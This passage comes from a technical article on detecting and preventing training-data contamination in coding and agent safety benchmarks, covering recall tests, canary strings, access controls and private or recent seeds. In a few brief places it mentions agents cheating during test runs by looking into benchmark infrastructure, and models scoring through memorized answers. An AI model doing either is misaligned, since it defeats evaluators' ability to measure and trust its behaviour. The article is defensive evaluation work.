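Containment of 98% is hard to explain without memorization. The projects were also not especially famous, since half had fewer than about 800 stars and only about 19 of the 186 had more than 5,211. So at least 11 of the 30 tasks on which Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% came from repositories with 5,211 stars or fewer, which is another reason not to rely on star counts.

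Copying did not guarantee success. Claude Opus 5's solve rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on tasks with containment above 50% than on the rest, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Claude Fable 5's was 0.6 points lower. Each model had only 24 to 30 tasks above 50%, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

A model may have seen a repository even when containment is low. It can know how a project works and still write its own version, or its developer may have trained it not to repeat code verbatim. The measure is also less useful for small changes. The bug fix in the running example may be a single line with fewer than 12 tokens, or there may be only one sensible way to write it.

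For patches, Raghavendra and colleagues used a simpler measure. They counted the lines that both the agent and the developers had added, and divided by the number that at least one of them had added. On refactoring tasks, where the agent reorganizes code without changing what it does, the average for successful attempts was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.11. They conclude that the models did not simply reproduce the original patches, but note that this doesn't prove the absence of contamination.

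An average can hide a few complete copies, however. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 75% containment on 13 of 186 tasks, which would barely move its mean. A builder who uses either measure should report how many attempts came close to a full match. The comparison takes almost no extra work, since the safety test already produces the agent's code.

### A recall test with a chance rate

BenchChecker, by Wu and colleagues, asks a model many small questions and compares the number of correct answers with the number expected from guessing. This measures how surprising the correct answers are, which is hard to do when experts or judge models decide what counts as recall. The method needs only the model's text output, so it also works on closed models. One of its two stages tests whether the model knows the repository, and the other checks whether a particular fix was in the repository at the training cutoff.

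For the repository test, Wu and colleagues take a snippet of code and cut it off just before a chosen word. The model has to continue the code. In their example, the names getOptions and enableTypeCheck keep appearing together in one project, so a snippet that contains the first name and stops before the second makes a good question. A snippet has to meet three conditions:

- It recurs in the repository, because models memorize repeated text more readily. The researchers look for duplicated code, repeated text such as license notices and comments, and words that often occur together.
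- The missing word is rare elsewhere. They check this against OctoPack, a large public collection of code, since a model can learn common words from any project.
- The missing word is hard to guess from the code before it. They measure this with a small language model, which is less likely to have memorized the repository. If part of the missing word already appears in the snippet, they ignore that part and score only the rest.

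When Wu and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified with StarCoder, an open code model, it identified every repository they had labeled as part of the training data and wrongly flagged none of the others. Removing any one condition made it less accurate. It found only 43% of the repositories in the training data without the requirement for repetition. It wrongly flagged 49% of those outside the training data without the requirement for rare words, and 32% without the check on guessability.

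The model generates many answers to each question. The question counts as a hit if any answer contains the exact missing word. Let n be the number of questions, k the number of hits and P₀ the chance of a hit when the repository was not in the training data. The probability of getting at least k hits by chance is:

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. Suppose P₀ is 0.1 and the builder asks 20 questions, so guessing would give two hits on average. Four or more hits would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so four hits are weak evidence that the model knows the repository. Six or more would occur by chance only about 1.1% of the time, so six hits are fairly strong evidence.

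This depends heavily on P₀, the chance rate. If P₀ were 0.2, six hits would be weak evidence (p ≈ 0.20). Wu and colleagues found that a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more regular and easier to guess. For closed models, they estimated P₀ for each one from repositories newer than its cutoff.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is only roughly true for snippets from one project. If a model can guess one name from the project's naming style, it can probably guess others. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicate questions to reduce this problem. Their full method also gives more weight to hits on rarer and harder words, so the count above is a simplified version.

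### Checking whether the fix was there

A model may have seen a repository without having seen the fix for a particular bug. The other stage of BenchChecker tests whether the fix was available for training, without querying the model. Because people who build code datasets usually collect recent versions of repositories, a dataset probably contains a fix if the developers merged it before the cutoff and it was still in the code at the cutoff.

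To check whether a repository already contained a fix at the cutoff, Wu and colleagues strip comments and formatting from the fix and find the corresponding function in the cutoff version. They then use a model to measure how similar the two pieces of code are in meaning. If every part of the fix has a close match, they treat the task as contaminated. If the result is unclear, they put the code from the cutoff version into the buggy program where the fix would go and run the tests. If the tests pass, the cutoff version contained an equivalent fix.

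In the running example, this check would divide the 120 well-known repositories into those whose public fix the model could have learned and those whose fix came too late for that. Even in the first group, the model may not be able to use the fix. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks whose fixes they had classified as seen but which all ten leading systems failed. In 16, the models looked for the bug in the wrong place.

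### How accurate BenchChecker is

Wu and colleagues validated the complete method on three open models (StarCoder-15B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeGen2-16B) and the six bug-fixing benchmarks. They report an AUC of around 0.9. The AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen contaminated task above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The method wrongly flagged no more than about one clean task in ten.

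Some of the labels behind these figures may be wrong. Wu and colleagues treat all three models as trained on The Stack v2. But StarCoder and CodeGen2 came out in May 2023, before that dataset's September cutoff, so they must have trained on an earlier version, though most older repositories were probably in both. The results for StarCoder2 are more reliable. Its AUC was 0.945 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.838 on GrowingBugs, a Java benchmark.

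The repository test on its own scored even higher, with an AUC close to 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all of the benchmarks' repositories were in The Stack v2, so the researchers had to add 100 Python and 100 Java repositories from after the cutoff as unseen examples. The test separates old, popular projects from new ones, but it is less clear how well it would separate two old projects if the developer had trained on only one of them. This limitation may not matter much for a safety benchmark, because a model that learned a project from other people's copies is still familiar with it.

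Most errors come from copied or changed code. Reuse of older code caused about 90% of the false alarms in the repository test, so a repository can trigger the test even if it is newer than the cutoff. In the other stage, 87% of the missed fixes had been in older versions or copies of the repository but were no longer recognizable at the cutoff. The method does not cover issue descriptions and discussions, which may describe a fix without containing any code. If a developer trained on full version histories, an old fix could be in the data even if it is gone from the cutoff version, so Wu and colleagues advise relying on the repository test alone in that case.

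BenchChecker's repository test detected every project in SWE-bench Verified and in the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark, for every closed model analyzed. Removing the tasks flagged as contaminated lowered the leading system's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified from 78.8% (394 of 500) to 74.7% (130 of 174). For GPT-4, a much older model, the rate fell from 22.4% to 12.9%. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, each of the ten leading systems lost at least 20% of its original pass rate. But 25 or fewer of these tasks remained after filtering, and they were largely the same for all ten systems. The leading system's drop, from 19 of 42 to 9 of 25, could easily be chance.

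These figures concern coding ability, not safety.

### Tests based on token probabilities

Some tests use the probability that a model assigns to each token of a text, because models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Min-K% averages the logarithms of the probabilities of only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 5%. An unseen passage usually contains a few unusual names or phrases with very low probabilities, while in a memorized passage even those are fairly likely. A high average therefore suggests that the model has seen the passage. Many closed models don't give users the probabilities that these tests need.

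The tests also fail when seen and unseen texts differ in other ways. Suppose a builder compares web pages from 2019 with pages from last month. The newer pages mention products and people that were unknown at the cutoff, so the model gives those names low probabilities. The 2019 pages would then look as if the model had trained on them, even if the developer had excluded every one. Differences in style cause the same problem, because formulaic text gets high probabilities whether or not the model has seen it.

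Wu and colleagues tested Min-K% with CodeGen2 on Defects4J, a Java benchmark. The method's AUC was 0.927 for detecting repositories but 0.434, slightly worse than guessing, for detecting individual contaminated fixes. The unseen repositories were all new projects, so age could explain part of the high score. The gap may also arise because small edits barely change the probabilities of a long piece of code. In one case, the whole fix replaced the number 1 with the word "right", and the scores before and after were almost identical.

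Combining evidence from many texts should reduce the noise. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 evaluations (60%) gave the correct result.

LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspect set of texts with a reference set that the model has not seen. It combines several probability-based scores, including one similar to Min-K%, to test whether the suspect set looks more familiar to the model overall. This works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. Zarzecki and colleagues found that the method sometimes gave false positives when they compared the training and test portions of a benchmark and the two portions differed in content.

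Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a synthetic reference set instead of a natural one. It trains a language model to imitate the suspect texts and write new endings for them, then uses those endings as the unseen examples. Benchmarks are usually too small for this, because a language model can't learn to write good imitations from a few thousand texts.

CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset in front of each text. The extra example normally helps a model predict text from a dataset it hasn't seen. If the model has memorized the dataset, the example helps less or makes predictions worse. The CoDeC score is the share of texts on which the model becomes less confident when the example is added.

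In one experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues tested methods of detecting training data on four sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on a public dataset called The Pile. They used 2,000 documents from each of several parts of The Pile. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, CoDeC in 16 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC reported training in every case, including the 16 where the model had not been trained on the documents. The four errors of LLM Dataset Inference were all failures to detect training data from web pages, one at each model size.

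Even a reliable version would be of limited use to the builder in the running example. LLM Dataset Inference needed 250 texts from each set to train its classifier and at least 1,000 for the final test, but the builder has only 200 seeds. Splitting repositories into files would provide more texts, but files from one project are not independent. The test would also give one answer for the whole set, but the builder needs to know which seeds the model has seen. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a developer's record of its training data is still better evidence than any of these tests.

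### Labeling each seed

A negative result can mean that the model doesn't know the seed or that the test was too weak to tell. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) separates audits that are invalid, because the comparison texts don't match, from those that are valid but too small. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) draws a related line between susceptibility, meaning that contamination was possible, and a confirmed incident. A builder can use both distinctions to sort seeds into three groups:

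| Label | What the builder needs |
|---|---|
| Familiar | The model reproduces details of the seed that were not in the prompt, and does so clearly more often than for similar material it cannot have seen. |
| Not shown to be familiar | A valid test found no such evidence, and it asked enough questions that it would probably have detected familiarity. |
| Unknown | The builder has run no test, has no suitable comparison material or asked too few questions. |

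Under this rule, a repository that appears in The Stack v2 or has many stars is "unknown" until someone tests the model's recall, since the model may not have trained on it or may have retained nothing from it. A seed from after the model's training cutoff also needs a test, because it may contain older code.

A negative result is more informative when the test has more questions. Suppose again that the chance rate is 0.1, and that the model would get 30% of the questions right for a repository it knows. If the builder asks 20 questions and requires six hits, the test finds only about 58% of the known repositories. If the builder asks 40 and requires nine hits, it finds about 89%, and an unseen repository still has less than a 2% chance of getting nine. So the builder should leave a repository with four hits out of 20 as "unknown", but could reasonably call one with four hits out of 40 "not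 shown to be familiar".

The builder should choose the threshold before running the test and allow for the number of seeds. If the model has seen none of the 80 obscure repositories, a threshold of five hits out of 20 would still flag three or four of them by chance, and a threshold of six would flag about one.

The label should also record what the model can recognize or reproduce. A model may recognize a repository's unusual names but be unable to reproduce the bug fix, or reproduce the fix but be unable to list the project's files. Someone investigating whether an agent noticed a planted credential, for example, would want to know whether the model can list the files originally in the credential's folder.

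These labels give a range for the share of familiar seeds. Suppose 90 of the 200 seeds are labeled familiar, 70 not shown to be familiar, and 40 unknown. If all the positive results are correct, at least 45% of the seeds are familiar. The share would be 65% if all the unknown seeds were also familiar, and higher if the tests missed any of the 70.

### Adapting the tests to web pages

A web page can keep its address for years while its text changes, so the builder should look at archived copies from around the training cutoff. This serves the same purpose as BenchChecker's check on the fix. If the sentence that matters to the scenario appeared only after the cutoff, the model probably didn't learn it from that page, though the training data might have included it from another source. Searching for a distinctive sentence will find copies that a search for the address misses.

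For a recall test, the builder can give the model the page's title, publisher and some of its text, stopping before a rare name or number. On a shop's returns page, for instance, the name of the warehouse that handles returns would be a better choice than "30 days", which many shops use. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar for books, using the names of characters who often appear together. They expect, but did not test, that the check on guessability matters less outside code, since ordinary language usually gives fewer clues about the next word.

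A single page may not contain enough rare details for 20 questions. The builder could also draw questions from text that repeats across the site, such as menus and legal notices, but correct answers would show only that the model has seen the site. If the scenario uses a local copy of a web application such as GitLab, familiarity with the application may be what matters. The builder could then ask which menu leads to a particular setting or how a button is labeled.

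To estimate the chance rate, the builder needs pages the model cannot have seen, ideally ones of the same type that the same site published after the cutoff. If the site changed its style in the meantime, the comparison has the same weakness as the probability tests. Pages from a similar site that kept its style can serve as a second check.

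## What canary strings can do for real material

A canary string is meant to keep a benchmark out of a model's training data, whereas a recall test shows what the model has already learned. The string is a unique marker, usually a long random code, that the builder puts in the benchmark's files. Builders can mark the files they write or copy, but not the original repository or the copies that model developers already have.

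*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea of canary strings to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models from 2022. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) says that every BIG-bench task contains a GUID, a standard type of identifier with 32 hexadecimal digits. Those digits have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, so a model that writes the right one has almost certainly seen it somewhere.

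### Filtering files and testing models

A developer filters on canaries by searching the training data for a list of known strings and deleting every document that contains one. A document may be a single file, so a canary in a project's README may not protect the project's other files. Some developers also delete related files, but a builder can't rely on that and should put the canary in every file.

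An outsider can use the same string to test a finished model. The tester turns off web search so the model can't look the string up. They then ask for the benchmark's canary, or give the first half and let the model continue. As with other recall tests, it's worth trying several prompts.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate when they act, describes a way to check the output. The first step looks for an exact copy, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. The second looks for near copies by comparing the canary with every stretch of text of the same length:

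similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer string)

The *AgentFairBench* canary has 28 characters, so a copy with one wrong character scores 27/28, or 96%. But the first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, which a model could guess. A model that guessed those and got the last six wrong would still score 79%, so the threshold has to be well above that. A fully random code avoids this problem.

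A model may also have learned a canary without being willing or able to write it out. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) points to a measure for such cases, canary exposure. The tester takes a set R of codes that could have been the canary, including the real one, and ranks them by the probability that the model gives each:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank of the real canary)

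With about a million possible codes (2²⁰), a canary ranked first has an exposure of 20, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. A canary that was not in the training data has about a one in a thousand chance of an exposure of 10 or more. Like Min-K%, this measure needs token probabilities.

### Which files the canary protects

Suppose the builder in the running example decides to publish the 200 scenarios and adds a canary to every file.

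| Material | Can the builder mark it? | Effect of a canary filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions, scoring rules and invented credentials | Yes | Removes the marked files |
| The builder's modified copies of the repositories | Yes, file by file | Removes these copies only |
| Transcripts of the builder's own test runs | Yes | Removes the marked transcripts |
| Other people's transcripts and discussions | Only if those people add the canary | Usually none |
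| The original repositories, including the public fixes | No | None |
| Forks, mirrors and code pasted elsewhere | No | None |
| Copies that developers collected earlier | No, even if the original gets a canary later | None |

Like secrecy, a canary string therefore helps against direct contamination but not derivative contamination. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks in general, since test sets often come from raw sources that have no canary.

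The builder could ask a project's maintainers to add a canary to the original repository. The maintainers would have little reason to agree, since many projects benefit when coding models can use them. Copies made before the canary was added would also still lack it.

Marking the files creates a further problem for safety tests, because a canary in a file the agent opens may reveal that this is a test. The builder should therefore keep canaries out of anything the agent reads. But Zhang and colleagues note that a provider may store the prompts sent to its model and train on them later, and the filter would miss a prompt without a canary. An agreement that the provider won't keep the prompts would solve this better than a canary would.

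A builder can also use canaries to detect cheating during a run. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding them in places an honest agent has no reason to look, such as the benchmark's own infrastructure. If one turns up in the agent's output, the agent has looked somewhere it shouldn't have. That canary should be different from the one for training data, or the builder won't know which kind of leak it indicates.

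### Which models have reproduced the BIG-bench canary

Canary strings did not keep all of BIG-bench out of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states in a footnote that portions of the benchmark were "inadvertently mixed into the training set". OpenAI found this in its contamination check and excluded BIG-bench from the reported results.

Most of the evidence that models can reproduce the canary itself comes from informal tests. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short blog post about other people's tests, reports that GPT-4-base (GPT-4 before its training as a chatbot) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can do this. GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 benchmark tasks, including one on social bias in language models. The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to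 the list of models that can reproduce the canary.

A simple explanation for Gemini is that Google does not filter on canaries, which the forum post says Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed. A reply under the post, apparently by Orr, says Google instead searches for the text of benchmark questions, whether or not a canary is present. The reply's writer considers this the stronger method but would prefer to use both. These forum comments by an employee are weaker evidence of company policy than a technical report would be.

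Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because Anthropic writes in the model's system card (its published report on the model) that it does filter on canaries. It describes three filters:

- The first deletes documents that contain five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- The second is for longer test items. It breaks texts into runs of 20 consecutive tokens and deletes a document if more than 40% of its runs overlap with a benchmark.
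- The third deletes documents with the BIG-bench canary or that of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organization, and may delete collections of associated documents too.

Anthropic acknowledges that the filters missed some test material, partly because of differences in formatting. Rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, were still in the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by models. In one published example, Claude's working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorization.

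A formatting difference could also have hidden the canary from the filter, or the model could have learned the canary at a stage of training that the filter didn't cover, but both explanations are guesses. In the later system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic refers to the same procedure and warns that contamination may have inflated the model's 99.79% score on AIME 2025. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and their filters may have changed.

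### What a reproduced canary means

A model that reproduces the BIG-bench canary may have seen the string outside the benchmark. People quote it in blog posts and forum discussions, and other benchmarks have included it in their own canaries so that existing filters would catch them. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn of false positives. For GPT-4, OpenAI's own check and the recalled code are much better evidence that the model trained on the benchmark than the string alone.

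A builder can make a positive result more informative by using a new canary and never printing it in a paper or blog post. It also helps to give the private part of a benchmark its own canary. *AgentFairBench* uses one canary for both its public repository and every private item. According to the benchmark's documentation, if a model reproduces the canary and its developer never had access to the repository, that is evidence of a leak from the private part. But outsiders can rarely show that a developer never collected a public repository. If the private items had their own canary, a model that reproduced it would be evidence of such a leak even if its developer had collected the repository.

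As with other recall tests, failure to reproduce a canary is even weaker evidence about whether a model trained on the material. The string may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorize it. Someone may also have removed the canary before reposting the files. A canary filter could then delete every marked copy and leave the unmarked ones, so the model would learn the scenarios but not the canary.

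Paraphrased items are also hard to detect. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that paraphrased versions of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had entered the model's training data. GPQA has no training portion, but the hosting site Hugging Face had labeled its only portion "train" by default. The model's developers tracked benchmark scores throughout the affected stage of training but mistook the slow rise for real improvement, and they learned of the problem only when members of the public inspected the data. A canary filter can't catch a paraphrase that has lost its canary, and a canary test on the finished model would probably have found nothing.

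Even a reliable negative result would cover only the builder's scenarios, so the builder still needs the recall tests to find out whether the model learned about the repositories in training.

### Passwords, access controls and licenses

Builders can combine a canary with stronger protection. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended both password-protecting published datasets and strictly following canaries when filtering training data. The main options for a safety benchmark differ in whom they stop:

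| Measure | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | Lets developers find and delete marked files | A developer ignores it, or someone removes it |
| Encryption | Keeps automated crawlers from reading the files, even if the password is public | Someone posts a decrypted copy |
| Gating | Requires users to log in or accept terms before they download the files | An approved user shares them |
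| License that forbids training | Gives the builder a legal objection | The developer never reads it, or disputes that it applies |
| Private test items | Keeps some of the scenarios from being published at all | The items leak through stored prompts or by accident |

Encryption probably gives published scenarios the most protection for the effort, because it prevents the most likely accident, a crawler collecting the files, and doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. It also takes researchers only a few seconds. A canary inside the encrypted files is still useful in case someone later reposts them.

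None of these measures applies to the original repository. A license is also limited when the scenarios contain real code, because the builder doesn't own that code. Copyleft licenses generally don't let someone who redistributes code add restrictions, so the builder could forbid training on the task descriptions but probably not on the copied files.

Agent safety benchmarks already use some of these protections. *AgentFairBench* has a canary and an unpublished portion. *AgentHarm* (2024), which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, has 440 test items based on 110 behaviors. It keeps 132 items in a private test set and 264 in a public one, partly so that the two scores can be compared later. If a model refuses far more often on the public items, it may have learned them.

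At a safety score of around 70%, a difference of up to about 10 points between sets of these sizes could be due to chance, and the true margin is probably wider because many items are variations on the same behavior. If a builder used the comparison with real repositories and drew the public and private scenarios from the same projects, it would also miss familiar seeds, because both sets would be equally familiar to the model.

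### Should developers filter on canaries?

The best argument for filtering by canary string is that it catches material a developer can't otherwise recognize. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives three examples of what a filter based on benchmark text may miss: benchmarks the developer didn't think to exclude, transcripts of models working through test questions, and discussions of the answers. The first matters most for private safety tests, because a developer can search for a canary without having seen the scenarios it marks. Anthropic likewise asks people to add canaries to benchmarks and to the model responses they publish.

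Searching for an exact canary string is also easy, and filtering out the documents that contain one removes few useful documents. Leaks may be more harmful than their size suggests, because developers usually train on only the documents that a quality filter ranks highest. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed benchmark items into a large collection of web text and ranked everything with four such filters. The filters that helped models learn most efficiently also tended to rank the benchmark items higher. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and a leaked item is among them, the model is about 20 times as likely to encounter it in a given batch of training data. Nobody appears to have tested whether agent safety scenarios rank as highly.

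The main argument against relying on canaries is that compliance is voluntary. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries work only if developers know about them and act on them, and that they can't stop a developer who wants a higher score. Outsiders can rarely check whether developers comply. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 developers' models in 2024, only nine came with open training data or adequate information about overlap with test sets.

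Orr, if the reply is his, objects that searching for the questions themselves also finds copies without a canary. This is a good reason to use text matching alongside canaries, because each method catches things the other misses.

Text matching could remove a seed, which a canary can't do. Suppose the builder inserts a credential into a file of 500 tokens and gives the modified file to a developer that uses Anthropic's 40% rule. The original file contains 481 runs of 20 tokens, and the insertion breaks at most 19 of them. The other 462, or 96%, still appear in the modified file, so the filter would delete the original as well as the builder's copy.

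This would happen only if the developer counted the repository's code as part of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 evidently learned at least some of the code behind SWE-bench Verified despite Anthropic's filters, since it could quote the lines from Astropy in OpenAI's audit. Developers also have a good reason not to remove every repository behind a popular benchmark. They would lose projects such as Django, and the model would become worse at helping the many people who use them.

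## Using private and recent seeds as a comparison

A canary string can't keep a public repository out of training data, but a builder can look for seeds that the model is unlikely to have read. A held-out private seed has never been public, and the builder keeps it from model developers. A recent seed is public but postdates the model's training cutoff. If an agent scores higher on safety with old public seeds than with similar private or recent ones, familiarity is a possible reason. Researchers have used both private and recent seeds in coding benchmarks, where the main difficulty has been making them similar enough to the old public seeds to compare.

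### Finding and cleaning private material

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) obtained 18 private repositories by buying code from early-stage startups or signing partnership agreements with them. A builder could also use its own organization's internal projects, abandoned company products, or work sessions recorded by volunteers.

Private tasks are easier to get than private seeds. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 new coding tasks and kept 76 of them secret. They barred the engineers from using an employer's or client's code in any form, and allowed proprietary code only if the engineer owned it and granted the rights. Of the 100 tasks, 98 were changes to public open-source projects, one added about 250 lines of the engineer's own code to a public project, and one used a codebase that its author owned. Vrdoljak and colleagues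 acknowledge that the public code is probably in the models' training data, so a high score on the 76 secret tasks could still partly reflect familiarity with the seeds.

A company that agrees to share its code may not be able to consent for everyone whose information the code contains. A repository can include employees' names and email addresses, customer records in the test data, and code that belongs to a contractor. The agreement should state which model providers will process the material, how long they may keep it, whether the builder may publish excerpts, and what happens if the owner withdraws. For a recorded session, the builder should ask permission from everyone who appears in it, including people whose messages the user pasted in.

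The builder then has to remove personal data and secrets from the whole version history, because a deleted password remains in older versions. Giving the agent a single snapshot without the history is simpler. The owner should also revoke the real credentials, especially for safety scenarios, since a search may miss some. If a working password remained in the running example, the agent could use it to log in to a live system, and the run would still count as safe because the scoring rule covers only the invented credential.

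Replacement names must also be consistent. If the colleague is "Maria" in one file and "Employee 7" in another, the agent may not be able to tell whose credential it has found.

### What a developer receives during a test

When an agent runs on a closed model, the developer's servers process every file the agent reads, so a private seed is no longer fully private after the first run. In the evaluation by Vrdoljak and colleagues, seven models attempted each task five times, and the requests passed through a hosting company's gateway to the model providers. After a few runs, a provider could have received most of the code relevant to a task.

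The builder can limit this exposure by choosing who runs the test. A developer that runs it gets the whole scenario, including the hazard and the scoring rule, but if the builder or an independent evaluator runs it, the developer gets only what the agent reads and writes. *SWE-rebench* (2025) takes this approach with a centrally maintained leaderboard for 294 tasks from 169 repositories, partly because teams that report their own results use different setups. A model with public weights can run on the builder's own hardware, which exposes nothing. For a closed model, the builder can ask the provider to agree not to keep the data, but has to trust the provider to honor the agreement.

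The first run on a private seed is the cleanest, because the model has already finished training and anything the developer keeps from the run can only affect later models. A builder can therefore divide the private seeds into batches and add an unused batch for each new generation of models. If the builder also logs which provider received each batch and when, they can compare a new model's results on a batch its developer has already processed with its results on a comparable unused one. If the model is safer on the older batch, that batch may have leaked.

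### Why a recent date is not enough

For recent seeds, the builder needs to know when the model's training data ends. A stated cutoff may not cover every stage of training, so the model's release date is safer to use. Text written after the release can't be in its training data unless the developer has updated the model under the same name, so the builder should record the exact version. For the code review benchmark *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) took proposed code changes from a six-month window and favored repositories with fewer stars. Kumar still could not rule out contamination, and recommends that future evaluations use only changes merged after the cutoff of each model tested. To compare two models, a builder should therefore use seeds newer than both cutoffs.

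Even a repository created after the cutoff can contain older material. Wu and colleagues applied BenchChecker's recall test to 580 repositories from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. The repositories were created between October 6 and December 31, 2023, and they describe them as having minimal overlap with the stated cutoffs of the three models tested. They report that about 15% of the repositories showed strong signs of memorization, though the exact counts are 78 for CodeLlama-34B, 82 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o, or 12% to 14%.

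Wu and colleagues explain that new repositories can reuse older code, structure or documentation. The test flagged one repository, xuechengzaixian, for all three models. That repository combines several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

Chance probably explains some of the other cases. The researchers flagged a repository when its p-value was below 0.05, so up to 29 of 580 unseen repositories could be false alarms. That leaves roughly 40 to 50 flagged repositories per model, or 7% to 9% of the total. A few may also have been in the training data in the ordinary way, if a model's real cutoff was later than the stated one. The models' code completions were up to 60% more accurate, in relative terms, in the flagged repositories. Memorization could explain this, but repositories full of standard code would also be easier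 to complete.

A new commit to an old project is an even weaker guarantee that a model hasn't seen the code. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 82 of the 100 tasks start from a version of the code dated August or September 2026, shortly before the researchers ran the models in early October, but most of that code could have been years old. A recent seed therefore still needs a recall test.

### Keeping recent seeds recent

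A seed from July 2026 is recent for a model with a June cutoff but not for its successor with a September cutoff, so the builder has to keep collecting new seeds. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that the supply depends on the pace of software development, the availability of repositories and the cost of writing and validating tasks. Kumar began with about 3,000 code changes and kept 350. At the same rate, a safety builder would need about 2,500 candidates to produce 290 scenarios. However, Kumar's filters selected for good review comments, so the rate for safety scenarios could be quite different.

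Replacing the seeds also changes the test. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which uses an automated pipeline to keep adding recent tasks. If a model scores lower on a newer edition of such a benchmark, the older edition may have been contaminated, but the newer tasks could also be harder. A builder can reduce this ambiguity by keeping some seeds in both editions and running the same model on each.

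### SWE-bench Pro's public and private sets

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of 1,865 tasks that combines public and private code. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, developed it.

| Set | Source | Tasks | Repositories | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Open-source projects with copyleft licenses | 731 | 11 | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | Other open-source projects with copyleft licenses | 858 | 12 | Neither |
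| Commercial | Proprietary code from startups | 276 | 18 | Scores |

The held-out and commercial sets test for different kinds of contamination. Both keep the finished tasks private, but only the held-out tasks use public seeds. If a model did better on the public set than on the held-out set, leaked tasks would be a likely cause. If it did better on the held-out set than on the commercial set, familiarity with public code would be a possible cause. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page, held-out results will not appear on the public leaderboards, so outsiders can compare only the public and commercial scores.

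At launch, the page reported these results for two models. The margins are rough 95% intervals calculated from the number of tasks:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points ± 5.2 |

Both models came out in August 2025, the month before the benchmark, so they can't have trained on its published tasks, but they could have seen the public repositories. The low scores on commercial code are consistent with two explanations. Scale Labs emphasizes that the models had not seen the code before, while Deng and colleagues attribute the scores to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases.

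The margins in the table also understate the uncertainty in the gaps, because tasks from the same repository tend to be similarly hard. According to Scale Labs, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while certain models solved more than 50% in others. If success rates typically differed by 12 points from one repository to another, the choice of repositories alone would give a margin of about 9 points, more than either gap, because there are only 11 public and 18 commercial repositories.

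The paper's own tables seem to show far larger gaps, but the scores probably come from different setups. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial one. The paper gives a limit of 50 steps for all models, while Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page lists the same 42.7% with a limit of 250 steps and no cost limit. GPT-5's public score rose from 23.1% at launch to 41.8% in a later run, though that run may also have used a higher reasoning setting. A change in setup can evidently affect scores more than the difference between public and private code.

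In a newer result reported by Morph, a software vendor that tracks the leaderboards, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. By the time this model was trained, the public tasks had been online long enough to enter training data, so leaked tasks may also have contributed to the gap.

### Why OpenAI withdrew its recommendation

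In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew this advice in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI attributes the withdrawal to broken tasks, which make up about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, rather than to contamination.

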